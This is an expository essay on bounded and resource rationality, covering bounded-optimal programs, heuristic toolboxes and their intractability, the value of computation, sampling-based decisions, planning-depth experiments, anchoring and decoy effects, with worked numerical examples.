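Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Simon with describing how many real decision-makers behave, but say that he left no general method for working out what a limited agent should do. A researcher could sometimes calculate the best threshold, but only after assuming that the agent would use a threshold at all. They therefore compare entire programs. The usual definition of a perfectly rational agent is on the left, and their definition of a bounded-optimal agent is on the right:

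$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f}\; V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $f$ is a policy that gives an action for each possible history of observations, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, and $V$ is the agent's expected utility in those environments. $M$ is a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run. Both agents maximise expected utility, but the perfectly rational agent has the best of all policies, including those that no machine could carry out in time, while the bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its machine can run.

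In tournament chess, a program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian say that it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it loses on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, or about 67 million, and can therefore hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given set of opponents. Any such program is bounded-optimal, although nobody knows which programs qualify.

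In simpler cases, Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program. One of their examples is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading a postcode, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. If the next letter always arrives after 10 seconds, the slowest method is best. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within those 10 seconds, the slowest method finishes only 30% of the time and is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second method is then the best of the three, because it finishes half the time and is worth 0.25 on average. The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine.

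### Adding explicit costs

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. In their most general definition, the best mind is the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime among all the minds that a human brain could support. Nobody can calculate this, so they divide life into separate decisions and define the best heuristic, or simple decision procedure, for each:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \,\in\, \mathcal{H}_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost of running } h\big] \Big)$$

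The set $\mathcal{H}_B$ contains the heuristics that brain $B$ can execute. The cost accounts for the time and attention that a person spends on one decision and so can't use for later ones.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two phone contracts, and the better one would save her 60. She can compare the monthly prices in one minute, which identifies the better contract 80% of the time. Or she can spend twenty minutes working out what each contract would cost for the calls she makes, which always identifies the better one. If a minute of her time is worth 1, the quick method is better, because it gains her $0.8 \times 60 - 1 = 47$ on average and the thorough method gains her $60 - 20 = 40$. If a minute is worth only 0.5, the thorough method is better, by 50 to 47.5.

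| | Perfectly rational | Bounded-optimal | Resource-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best among | All policies | All programs the machine can run | All heuristics the brain can execute |
| Measure of success | Expected utility | Expected utility | Expected utility of one decision, minus the cost of making it |
| Effect of slow thinking | None | Events overtake the agent | A higher cost |

The explicit cost makes models easier to build, but as with rewards, a modeller who can set it freely can make either choice look optimal. The modeller therefore has to estimate the value of the shopper's time from separate evidence, such as her hourly wage or her behaviour in another task. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for generating models of the mind, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also define a weaker version, in which a heuristic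 only has to be the best given what the person and her ancestors have been able to learn about the environment.

### Why good actions no longer add up to a good policy

An agent with unlimited resources has the best policy if it takes the best action in every state, so an observer can judge its actions one at a time. This is no longer true when the agent can only run programs that fit within limited resources.

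In a hypothetical game, a procedure scrambles any string of 512 zeros and ones into another such string. No two strings give the same result, so each scrambled string has exactly one source. A player sees a scrambled string and wins a prize for naming the number of ones in its source. Scrambling is quick, but nobody has a practical way to reverse it, and the scrambled string gives no usable clue to the number of ones in the source. Cryptographers believe such procedures exist, though nobody has proved it.

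An unlimited agent reverses the scrambling and wins every time. A real player can hardly do better than always saying 256, the most common number, which is right about 3.5% of the time. Suppose one particular string has a source with 270 ones. The best action is to say 270, and a programmer can easily write a feasible program that answers 270 to this string and 256 to all others. The same is true of every other string. But there are about $10^{154}$ strings, and a computer that stored a trillion answers would cover only one in $10^{142}$ of them. So although some feasible program takes the best action for any given string, no single feasible program does so for more than a tiny share of them.

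The proof that the Bellman equation yields the best policy assumes that an agent can combine the best actions for different states into one policy. A limited agent has to fit its whole policy into one program, so the memory or time it uses for one state is not available for the others.

Everyday habits work in a similar way. Suppose a commuter always takes the train, although the bus would be ten minutes faster on one morning in ten. She has the timetables, but working out which is faster would take her three minutes each morning. Checking would save her only one minute a day on average, so she is right never to do it. Taking the train when the bus is faster is a mistake if we look only at that morning, but it is part of the best policy available to her.

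To show that someone is not bounded-optimal, a critic must therefore describe a different program that the person could have run and that does better over all the situations she faces. Finding a choice that turned out worse than another is not enough. This requirement makes the theory fairer to people but also harder to refute.

### Who decides how to decide?

The commuter has to work out that checking the timetables isn't worthwhile, which also takes thought. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian interpret this as choosing the best sequence of computations for every decision. In chess, such an agent would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move within the time limit. But identifying those positions may be harder than choosing a move. Making that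 calculation efficient as well would require a further calculation, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by evaluating the program from outside. A designer compares the programs, and the machine runs the one it is given. The program doesn't have to contain the utility function or a proof that no other program is better. For people, Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, childhood development and learning take the designer's place. On this view, the commuter takes the train out of habit, which she formed over years when checking was rarely worth the effort. She never has to solve the equation that defines the best heuristic.

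### Can anything find the best program?

The designer now has to find a good program, and this may also be infeasible. Gerd Gigerenzer, the psychologist who leads the research on simple heuristics, and his colleagues have long argued that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". He proposes instead that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics that suit the environments in which they use them. However, some process still has to supply those heuristics.

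*Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) raised this problem, and *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) developed it further. In their model, each heuristic is a list of cues in a fixed order, with an action for each cue and a default action at the end. For example, a person deciding whether to trust a stranger might refuse if the stranger asks for money in advance, otherwise agree if a friend knows him, and refuse by default. Another list of the same kind selects the heuristic to use. The environment specifies which cues are present in each situation and which actions are satisfactory there. The task is to find a toolbox of such lists that chooses satisfactory actions often enough.

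Rich and colleagues prove that finding even a minimally adequate toolbox of heuristics is intractable. Under a standard assumption in computer science, any method guaranteed to succeed in every environment needs a computing time that becomes astronomical as the problem grows. This applies to natural selection, learning and any mixture of the two, even if the environment evolved together with the toolbox. The number of possibilities doesn't by itself make the problem hard. With 20 cues, a single heuristic has $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, and trying one per second would take 77 billion years. But 20 names have just as many possible orders, and anyone can alphabetize them within a minute.

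Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, extend the argument to resource rationality and to the theory that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. Both theories make thinking feasible by assuming that evolution has already produced the right design, and the search for that design is intractable. By contrast, evolution could feasibly arrive at the design of a perfectly rational mind, but that mind could not feasibly do the thinking.

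Van Rooij and Kwisthout conclude that the problem remains even if the claim is only that people behave as if they had the best program. They examine the five most sensible meanings of "as if" in such explanations, and none avoids the problem. If no feasible process could produce the behaviour, people can't be producing it, however their minds work.

Part of the reply to the regress still holds despite this objection. A program can be the best one for a machine even if nobody has found it, so bounded optimality still makes sense as a standard. But we can no longer safely assume that people meet this standard just because evolution and learning have had time to work. Lieder and Griffiths accept a version of this point, since they expect the processes that adapt people's heuristics to be limited too.

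Good heuristics may still evolve, because the proofs concern only guarantees that cover every possible environment, and the environments in which people actually live may be easier. Rich and colleagues themselves call the toolbox theory incomplete, not wrong. It lacks an account of which features of real environments make adaptation feasible. Until someone provides one, a claim that people use the best feasible program needs evidence for each kind of decision.

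### Too little computation

Limits on computation, information capacity and experience have different effects. A person who lacks computation has the relevant facts but can't work out what follows from them, so more time helps. If she lacks information capacity, she can't take in or act on all the details of her situation, so a simpler situation helps. If she lacks experience, she needs more practice.

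In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2024) criticises economists for ignoring the limit on computation. Rational expectations is the assumption that people's forecasts agree with the predictions of the economist's own model. John Muth introduced it in 1961 with the example of a single market. Suppose good weather is about to add 10 units to the wheat supply. Growers cut production by one unit for every unit they expect the price to fall, and the price falls by one for every extra unit of wheat on the market. If growers expect no change, the price falls by 10. If they expect a fall of 10, they cut production by 10 and the price doesn't fall. If they expect a fall of 5, they cut production by 5 and the price falls by 5, so only that forecast is correct.

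This is easy to calculate in one market. In newer models of the whole economy, households differ in income and wealth, and interest rates depend on how assets are distributed among them. To forecast interest rates, a person considering a mortgage would therefore have to forecast the entire distribution. The distribution becomes part of the state in her Bellman equation, even though she only cares about prices. With ten wealth brackets and shares measured in tenths, there are 92,378 possible distributions. With twenty brackets and shares measured in twentieths, there are 69 billion. Economists have nicknamed the full version of the equation the "Monster equation", and it is hard to solve even with their best computational methods.

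Friedman's defence, that a model only has to predict well, doesn't help much if economists can't solve the model to get its predictions. According to Moll, this difficulty has kept such models from explaining financial crises and other large booms and busts. He would keep the assumption that people optimise, but let them forecast prices directly. Any replacement forecasting rule, he argues, must be computable, fit the evidence on how people form expectations, and produce forecasts that adapt when economic policy changes. He doesn't claim to have found a rule that meets all three conditions.

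### Too little information or experience

*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between two limits on information. One is on policy complexity, which is how much a person's actions depend on her situation. The other is on how much she can learn about the environment. Under this second limit, it can be sensible to aim for a policy that is good enough rather than optimal, because it takes less information to learn.

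This is another justification for satisficing, and its strength depends on how long the learner will use what she learns. In Arumugam and colleagues' bound on her total loss over $K$ attempts, the part due to learning grows with $\sqrt{K}$, while the part due to aiming below the optimum grows with $K$. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by 100. A tourist staying for a week may do well to learn one reliable route through the city, while a resident has more reason to look for the best one.

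*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2025) simulates households that are still learning how much to spend and save. Each household makes the best choice given its current estimate of the future value of its savings. It updates this estimate with a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of values. Every household starts with the rational solution, so its later errors come from its experience and how it learns.

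Kaplowitz uses this model to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Peter Ganong and colleagues studied unemployed Americans during the 2020 recession, when administrative delays meant that similar people received extra benefits at different times. People who previously had little money in the bank spent 53% of a payment within a month, while those who previously had more spent 29%. Yet the payments were so large that neither group was short of cash at the time. Ulrike Malmendier and Leslie Shen found that people who have experienced more unemployment generally spend less than other people with the same current income and wealth.

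The findings are compatible because a household can spend less than another overall and still spend a larger share of any extra money it receives. Suppose two households have the same savings, but one normally spends 2,000 a month and the other, which has been through more unemployment, spends 1,800. If each receives an extra 1,000 and the first spends 34% of it while the second spends 50%, their spending rises to 2,340 and 2,300.

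Other explanations have trouble accounting for this combination. Impatience would make people spend more of a payment, but it would also raise their spending in general. Fear of losing a job again would lower their spending in general, but Kaplowitz shows that it would also lead them to save more of the payment. In his simulations, households with previously low savings spend 50% of a payment and the others spend 34%, while households with more past spells of unemployment spend less overall. The 16-percentage-point difference is about two thirds of the one Ganong and colleagues observed.

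These results show that incomplete learning could produce both patterns, but they are not strong evidence that it does. The modeller chooses the network and the speed of learning, and the simulated households start out with the rational solution, which real households don't. The simulated households are also limited by how they learn, not just by how much they have experienced, because an ideal learner with the same history would draw better conclusions from it. In long simulations, they seem to drift back towards the rational solution, but Kaplowitz examines them over 50 quarters, or twelve and a half years, during which their past still affects what they do.

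### Can ignoring information improve a decision?

Heuristics save effort, and Gigerenzer claims they can also be more accurate than methods that use all the available information. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes a heuristic as a combination of three rules for where to look for information, when to stop looking and how to decide. With the recognition heuristic, for example, a person who recognises only one of two options assumes that it scores higher and ignores everything else. Someone who has heard of Serena Williams but not of Jane Doe will bet on Williams and usually win. Gigerenzer's school calls a heuristic ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which people use it.

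The argument that less information can mean more accuracy relies on a result from statistics. If we leave out unavoidable noise, the average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the amount by which an estimate is wrong on average. Variance is the amount by which it changes from one sample to the next. A method that ignores information often has more bias but less variance.

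Suppose the average quality of restaurants in a town varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the quality of meals at any one restaurant varies with a standard deviation of 3. A diner wants to estimate a new restaurant's average quality after one meal there. She can use the quality of that meal as her estimate, use the town average, or take a weighted average of the two.

| How she estimates quality | Weight on the meal | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
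|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the meal | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Ignores the meal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ideal estimate with the right prior | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Bayesian estimate with a wrong prior | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Ignoring the meal is far better than trusting it completely. But an ideal agent that knows how much restaurants and meals vary does slightly better still by giving the meal a small weight. When such an agent acts alone and getting the information uses no resources, the agent can't expect to gain by ignoring the information, since it could always choose a weight of zero. Gigerenzer is therefore right about methods that give too much weight to small samples, but not about an ideal agent with the right prior.

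His school would answer that people rarely have the right prior. *Embodied Heuristics* (2021) argues that Simon wanted to study decisions under uncertainty, where the conditions for the standard theory don't hold, and that economists wrongly turned his idea into optimisation under constraints. The last row of the table supports part of this answer. A diner who believes that restaurants differ as much as meals do gives her one meal a weight of 0.5 and does worse than if she had ignored the meal.

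But a heuristic can also be wrong for its environment. If the restaurants differed with a standard deviation of 5, ignoring the meal would give an error of 25, compared with 9 for trusting it. Someone or something has to match the heuristic to its environment, and Rich and colleagues proved that this task is intractable in general.

The situation changes when other agents respond to the kind of agent they face. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, two perfect agents will defect in the last round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning they defect from the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can sustain near-complete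 cooperation. In the simplest case, a player with fewer memory states than rounds can't count down to the last round, so she can't plan to defect in it.

### A theorem that fails for limited agents

Results about perfectly rational agents are not always even approximately true of agents that are nearly perfect. In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, as long as it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this result fails for an agent that makes slightly suboptimal choices.

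Suppose the agent may choose any option whose value is at most $\epsilon$ below the best. At step 1, it considers changing itself into an agent that will do badly from step $t$ onwards. Because it discounts the future, a loss of $x$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}x$ at step 1. It may therefore accept the change as long as the later loss is no larger than

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

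If the agent could not modify itself, it would choose again at step $t$ with the same small tolerance for error as before. But after it modifies itself, a different and worse agent makes that choice.

With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent can achieve a total discounted reward of at most 10. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, its choices are nearly perfect at first, but the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps. After about 66 steps, the agent could lose the full 10.

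Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors don't deteriorate in this way. For example, if the agent's reward function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, its total loss is at most 0.2, however much time has passed. It judges every change to itself using almost correct knowledge, so it never accepts one that looks worse to it. Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases and assume that the agent can change itself at any time without anyone correcting it, so an agent that makes small errors may lose much less than in those worst cases.

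## How can the cost of thinking explain what people do?

The shopper with two phone contracts chose between a quick method and a thorough one before she started. But people can usually stop thinking at any moment, and what they have worked out so far helps them decide whether to go on. If the shopper finds after a minute that one contract costs three times as much as the other, she doesn't need the remaining nineteen minutes. Some resource-rational models therefore treat each step of thought as a separate choice.

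### The value of one more thought

I. J. Good's proposal that a rational agent should take the costs of deliberation into account needs a measure of what a thought is worth. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald provided one in 1991. Let $b$ be the agent's present beliefs and $U(a \mid b)$ the expected utility of action $a$ given those beliefs. A computation $c$ changes the beliefs to $b'$, which the agent can't know beforehand. If the agent has to act immediately afterwards, the value of the computation is

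$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a \mid b')\Big] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge, which takes 30 minutes, or by a tunnel, which is equally likely to take 20 or 50. The tunnel averages 35 minutes, so without further thought she takes the bridge. If she spends two minutes recalling when the tunnel is usually busy, she can work out how long it will take today. Half the time she will then take the tunnel and save 10 minutes, so thinking saves 5 minutes on average, or 3 after subtracting the two spent thinking. If the tunnel instead takes either 32 or 38 minutes, she is still unsure how long it will take, but the bridge is faster either way. Thinking would then lose her two minutes, so she should take the bridge without thinking further.

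The formula undervalues thoughts that only help in combination with later ones. The complete model is a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, plus one final action, which is to stop and act. Its Bellman equation is

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{ \max_a U(a \mid b),\;\; \max_c \big( \mathbb{E}_{b'}[V(b')] - \text{cost}(c) \big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of the best next computation if the agent also thinks optimally afterwards. When computation is free, the agent performs every computation that could affect its choice, then acts as an ordinary optimal agent would. When computation is costly, the agent stops earlier, and where it stops determines which errors the model predicts.

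### Deciding from a few samples

People often can't put a number on a probability but can imagine possible outcomes. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many of these outcomes, or samples, a person should imagine before choosing.

Suppose that, given everything she knows, option A is better than option B with probability 0.7. She can't access this number directly, but in each sample A comes out better with probability 0.7. She draws an odd number of samples and follows the majority. If $q$ is the chance that the majority favours A, she chooses the better option with probability $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$. The table shows the results. Its last two columns give her expected winnings, as a percentage of the prize, after subtracting the cost of the samples.

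| Samples | Chooses A | Is right | Net, if a sample costs 0.02 of the prize | Net, if a sample costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | **56%** | 57% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% | 53.5% | **58.5%** |
| 7 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% | – | – |

If computation were free, the optimal policy would be to choose A every time. A person who draws one sample chooses A only 70% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching and have often regarded it as a mistake. But if each sample has a cost of 0.02, one is the best fixed number to draw, because the first sample raises her accuracy by 8 percentage points and the next two together add only 3.4.

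She can do slightly better by deciding after each sample whether to take another. If she stops once two samples agree, she is right 61.4% of the time and needs only 2.4 samples on average. Subtracting a cost of 0.02 per sample leaves her with 56.5%. Vul and colleagues tested two flexible rules of this kind and found that the best number of samples was still very low.

Vul and colleagues measured the cost of thinking in time. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each choice takes one second to carry out, and mistakes carry no penalty. If she guesses, she makes 100 choices and gets about 50 right. If she draws one sample per choice and each sample takes another second, she makes only 50 choices, so she can't do better even if all of them are right. Sampling makes more sense when a mistake loses as much as a correct choice gains. In that case, they calculated that one sample is best, averaged over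 easy and hard choices, whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample.

People often behave as if they had drawn very few samples. In one dataset, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories. Their average answers matched a Bayesian model that weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But each person's answers across seven test objects looked as though they came from only one or a few rules, and more people seemed to use the more probable rules. Similarly, travellers' choices in the airline experiment fitted a model that draws a single hypothesis per route. People might also differ because they know different things, but Vul and colleagues cite experiments in which the same person guessed more than once and made independent errors, as would be expected if each guess used a separate sample.

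The argument assumes that people can draw samples from the right distribution with a modest, constant amount of computation. In large problems, even one good sample may be hard to produce. Johan Kwisthout and colleagues argued in 2011 that adequate approximations to Bayesian inference can be intractable too, and taking only a few samples doesn't remove that difficulty.

### Making planning visible

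Someone who plans several steps ahead has to decide which possible futures to consider as well as how long to think. Their actions reveal little about these decisions, because many different trains of thought lead to the same move. In four experiments from 2022, a group of psychologists therefore had people do their planning on a screen.

Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web of circles in three steps. Each circle contained a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Each value stayed hidden until the participant clicked on its circle, and every click caused a three-second delay. At first, participants could click only on circles next to the start or to one they had already opened, as if they were thinking forwards from the present.

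If clicks caused no delay, an optimal policy would open every circle that could affect the choice of route. When they do, the optimal policy weighs the value of each click against the delay. Half the time, the first click reveals a gain of 5 or 10 points, and the participant takes that route. Otherwise she takes another route, where she can expect 0. The click is therefore worth $(5 + 10)/4 = 3.75$ points, and if the delay bothers her more than losing 3.75 points would, she should move at random without clicking. Later clicks lose their value once one route is far enough ahead.

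The researchers calculated the optimal policy for different costs per click and compared it with 48 heuristic models. Each heuristic model searches in one of three orders:

- **Breadth-first:** it looks at all the first steps, then all the second steps, and so on.
- **Depth-first:** it follows one route to the end before it starts another.
- **Best-first:** it extends whichever route looks best so far.

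The models combine these orders with any of four ways to save effort: stopping at a route that is good enough, stopping when one route is much better than the next best, abandoning bad routes, and ignoring everything beyond a certain depth.

In the first experiment, the 95 participants earned on average 0.92 points per round less than was possible with their number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. They opened a circle on a currently best route, as best-first search does, 81.5% of the time. The optimal policy also resembles best-first search here, but less closely when clicks cost little, because an unexplored route may then be worth checking even if another looks good. Consistent with this, people who clicked more followed best-first search less. The optimal model fitted 45 people best, some version of best-first search fitted 41, and other models fitted the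 remaining nine.

That result alone could mean that people always search best-first. In the second experiment, 298 people planned in one of three environments, each with four separate routes of five steps. When only the first step of each route could hold a large gain or loss, people looked across the routes before going deeper. When only the last step could hold one, they followed a route to its end, even past small losses. When all steps varied equally, they extended the best route so far. In each environment, the search order that gave the best return for effort also best predicted what people did. No single heuristic could explain behaviour in all three.

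The third experiment let people open any circle. When the largest amounts were at the end, they usually started there and worked backwards. But when all steps mattered equally, they opened 92.4% of circles in forward order, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model, although this hardly affected their earnings. The tendency to think forwards was even stronger when people planned road trips between cities and typed in a city's name to see its hotel price. In that task, the optimal model matched people's behaviour less well than breadth-first search did, but it became the best match once a preference for thinking forwards was added.

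The optimal model predicted people's behaviour better than the heuristics did in most of the environments, after the researchers had fitted a cost per click and, in the last two experiments, a preference for thinking forwards. Planning well was easier in these experiments than it often is, because the values stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them, and people practised in one environment with immediate feedback. The findings support the claim that people choose well what to consider next, but they don't show how well people do this in their heads.

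### Looking only as far as necessary

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people look about as far ahead as a problem requires, using a task without clicks. The researchers analysed data from 65 people who tried to solve up to 90 puzzles on their phones. They had a minute per puzzle to trace a path through a grid, collecting all the "gems" without passing through the same point twice, and faster solutions earned more points. Always going to the nearest gem solves the easiest puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan a route through several gems, up to eight.

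*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares how people and eight simulated planners, with depths from 1 to 8, collect gems in puzzles. A planner of depth 3 finds the shortest path through three gems, follows it, and then plans again. The comparison uses only the gems that people collected before they first turned back, since these show their initial plan. For puzzles that required a given depth, the planner with that depth most often matched people best. A planner that used the minimum depth each puzzle required matched people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

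An agent that could plan without effort would plan the whole path every time. The evidence that people don't do this is weaker than the main result suggests. People's choices were noisier than those of the simulated planners, so the researchers also tested planners that sometimes move at random. These fitted better, but the adaptive planner then had no clear advantage over one that always plans eight gems ahead, which is the whole path in these puzzles. The model also needed more random moves for harder puzzles, which could hide cases where people didn't plan far enough ahead.

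It is also unclear how people could know the right depth before solving the puzzle. They may get a rough impression of it from the layout. Or they may try a short plan first and extend it whenever it leads to a dead end, in which case they would stop at the minimum depth without estimating it.

### Leaving out unlikely or unpleasant branches

A planner can also save effort by ignoring, or pruning, some branches of the tree of possible futures. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, tested whether people ignore unlikely outcomes. In the experiment, 57 young adults (aged 18 to 35) and 50 older adults (65 to 75) steered a spaceship between planets that added or used up fuel. At each of three steps, they could move to the next planet with certainty or jump to a more distant one. A jump reached its target 90%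 of the time in some rounds and 50% in others. When it missed, the spaceship landed on one of the target's two neighbours.

A move has one possible outcome and a jump has three, so a full plan of three choices has $4^3 = 64$ branches. A planner that assumes every jump succeeds has $2^3 = 8$. Suppose a move gives 10, a jump's target is worth 20, and the target's neighbours, where failed jumps land, are worth −20 each. The planner values the jump at 20 and chooses it over the move. This is correct in rounds where jumps succeed 90% of the time, because the jump is worth 16 on average, but wrong in rounds where they succeed 50% of the time, because it is worth 0. In simulations of the whole task, planners that ignored failed jumps did as well as full planners in the 90% rounds and achieved 89% of the full planners' performance in the 50% rounds.

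If computation took no time or effort, the optimal policy would consider all 64 branches. Sass and colleagues compared models that consider every branch with models that prune some, and the pruning models fitted the behaviour of both age groups better. People also planned less than three steps ahead. In the 90% rounds, young adults planned 2.2 steps ahead and older adults 1.6.

The best model needed another assumption, that people undervalue uncertain outcomes. According to its estimates, young adults treated a 90% chance of 100 points as worth about 75, and older adults treated it as worth 36. Undervaluing these outcomes saves no calculation and loses points, so the cost of thinking doesn't explain it. The results also don't show that people pruned because they had weighed effort against accuracy. They may ignore unlikely outcomes whatever the consequences. Sass and colleagues suggest testing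 this with a task in which pruning loses many points, to see whether people stop.

An earlier study, by Quentin Huys and colleagues in 2012, gives some reason to suspect that people prune their plans by reflex. It found that people stop considering a sequence of moves as soon as they come to a large loss. A planner with unlimited computation would look further, because a route that loses 50 and then gains 100 may be the best one available. A planner with limited time might sensibly drop the route, since most routes that start with a large loss end badly. But people kept pruning after large losses even when this was clearly counterproductive, whereas a planner that weighed the value of each thought would have stopped pruning in those cases.

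### Estimates that stop too early

When people estimate a number, their answers often stay too close to the number they started from. This is called anchoring. In 2018, Falk Lieder and colleagues derived it from the cost of thinking. In their model, a person starts from an anchor and improves her estimate in small steps, each of which takes time.

Suppose someone is asked when George Washington was first elected president. She starts from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the right answer on average. She doesn't know how large the gap is, but in questions like this it is usually about 20 years. She can therefore expect the first adjustment to remove 4 years of error, the second 3.2 and the seventh 1.05. If the time each adjustment takes matters as much to her as one year of error, she should make seven, which leaves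 21% of the gap. The right answer is 1789, so she says about 1786. If time matters twice as much, she should make only four adjustments, and she says about 1784.

If computation were free, she would keep adjusting until the starting point no longer affected her estimate. When computation is costly, the best policy produces a predictable bias that grows with the anchor's distance from the correct answer, because she makes the same number of adjustments whether the gap is 10 years or 40. The bias should also shrink as errors become more costly and grow as time becomes more costly. Lieder and colleagues varied these two costs separately in two experiments, and people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly.

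The theory is most convincing when people choose their own anchor, since 1776 is a sensible place to start. It is harder to see why anyone would start from the last digits of their social security number when pricing a box of chocolates. Perhaps the experimenter makes them consider that number as a price by asking whether they would pay more or less than it, and adjusting away from it then takes effort. The model can explain why people adjust too little, but explaining why they start there requires this extra assumption.

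### Why an inferior option can change a choice

Suppose someone chooses between a 40% chance of 25, called the target, and an 80% chance of 12.50, called the competitor. Both are worth 10 on average. The experimenter then adds a decoy, a 35% chance of 20, worth 7 on average. The target has a higher probability and a larger prize than the decoy, while the competitor has only a higher probability. Nobody should choose the decoy, but adding one like it makes people more likely to choose the target.

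An optimal agent that could compute exactly and without effort would calculate the values of all three options and ignore the decoy. The noisy-optimal rule doesn't predict the decoy effect either, because under that rule adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two.

Chen, Chang and Howes's *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* explains the effect by assuming that people can't calculate values exactly. Its simulated agent can estimate an option's value by multiplying probability and prize, or compare two options on a single feature, such as probability. Both operations are prone to error. The agent receives 1 for choosing the most valuable option and −1 otherwise, minus a cost for each operation. It learns by reinforcement learning which operations to use and when to stop.

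Such an agent can learn from the decoy. Suppose the values of options are spread evenly between 0 and 100. An option the agent knows nothing about has an expected value of 50, which rises to 67 if the agent learns that the option beats another one. The target clearly beats the decoy, whereas the competitor's comparison with the decoy is mixed and reveals little. So when the agent's rough calculations rate the target and the competitor about equally, it does well to choose the target. People lose nothing by doing this in the experiments, because the target and the competitor are equally valuable by design.

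Chen and colleagues found that an agent that could both calculate and compare earned more than agents that could do only one. It also chose the target more often than the competitor in the three sets of problems where people had done so. In a fourth set, where the decoy favoured neither option, neither people nor the agent showed this preference. The effect also occurs outside gambles. In an experiment by Jennifer Trueblood, people judged which of three suspects was most likely to have committed a crime, and a decoy made them more likely to pick the suspect who looked guiltier than the decoy on both kinds of evidence.

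The effect depends on calculation errors, since an agent that calculates perfectly has no use for comparisons, and the modeller chooses how large those errors are. Eye-tracking provides some separate support, because people look back and forth between options more often than they study one option fully before moving on, as expected if they were comparing features.

### Reasoning as an economic choice

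Economists usually assume that people already know the optimal policy, even when economists struggle to compute it. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, model people who know everything relevant about their circumstances but still have to work out what to do. They can learn about the action values $Q^*(s,a)$ by observing how satisfied they are after acting, as in Q-learning, or by reasoning about the consequences, which takes effort. The simulated households in Kaplowitz's model, by contrast, learn about the future value of their savings only from experience.

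A Gaussian process represents the agent's beliefs about the action values, with a best estimate and a degree of uncertainty for every action in every situation. The agent expects similar situations to have similar values. A household that learns how much to save on an income of 3,000 therefore also becomes more certain about how much to save on 3,100, but hardly more certain about 10,000.

The cost of reasoning depends on how much it reduces uncertainty, measured by entropy. In a simplified version, remaining uncertainty also has a cost, proportional to the variance of the person's estimate of the optimal policy. The person reasons until the variance falls to a fixed threshold, and doesn't reason at all if it is already below. With a threshold of 4, a household that has a variance of 3 at its usual income follows its existing estimate. If it inherits money and the variance at its new wealth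 is 9, it reasons until the variance falls to 4. The model therefore predicts habit in familiar situations and deliberation in new ones. If reasoning had no cost, the household would know the optimal policy in both.

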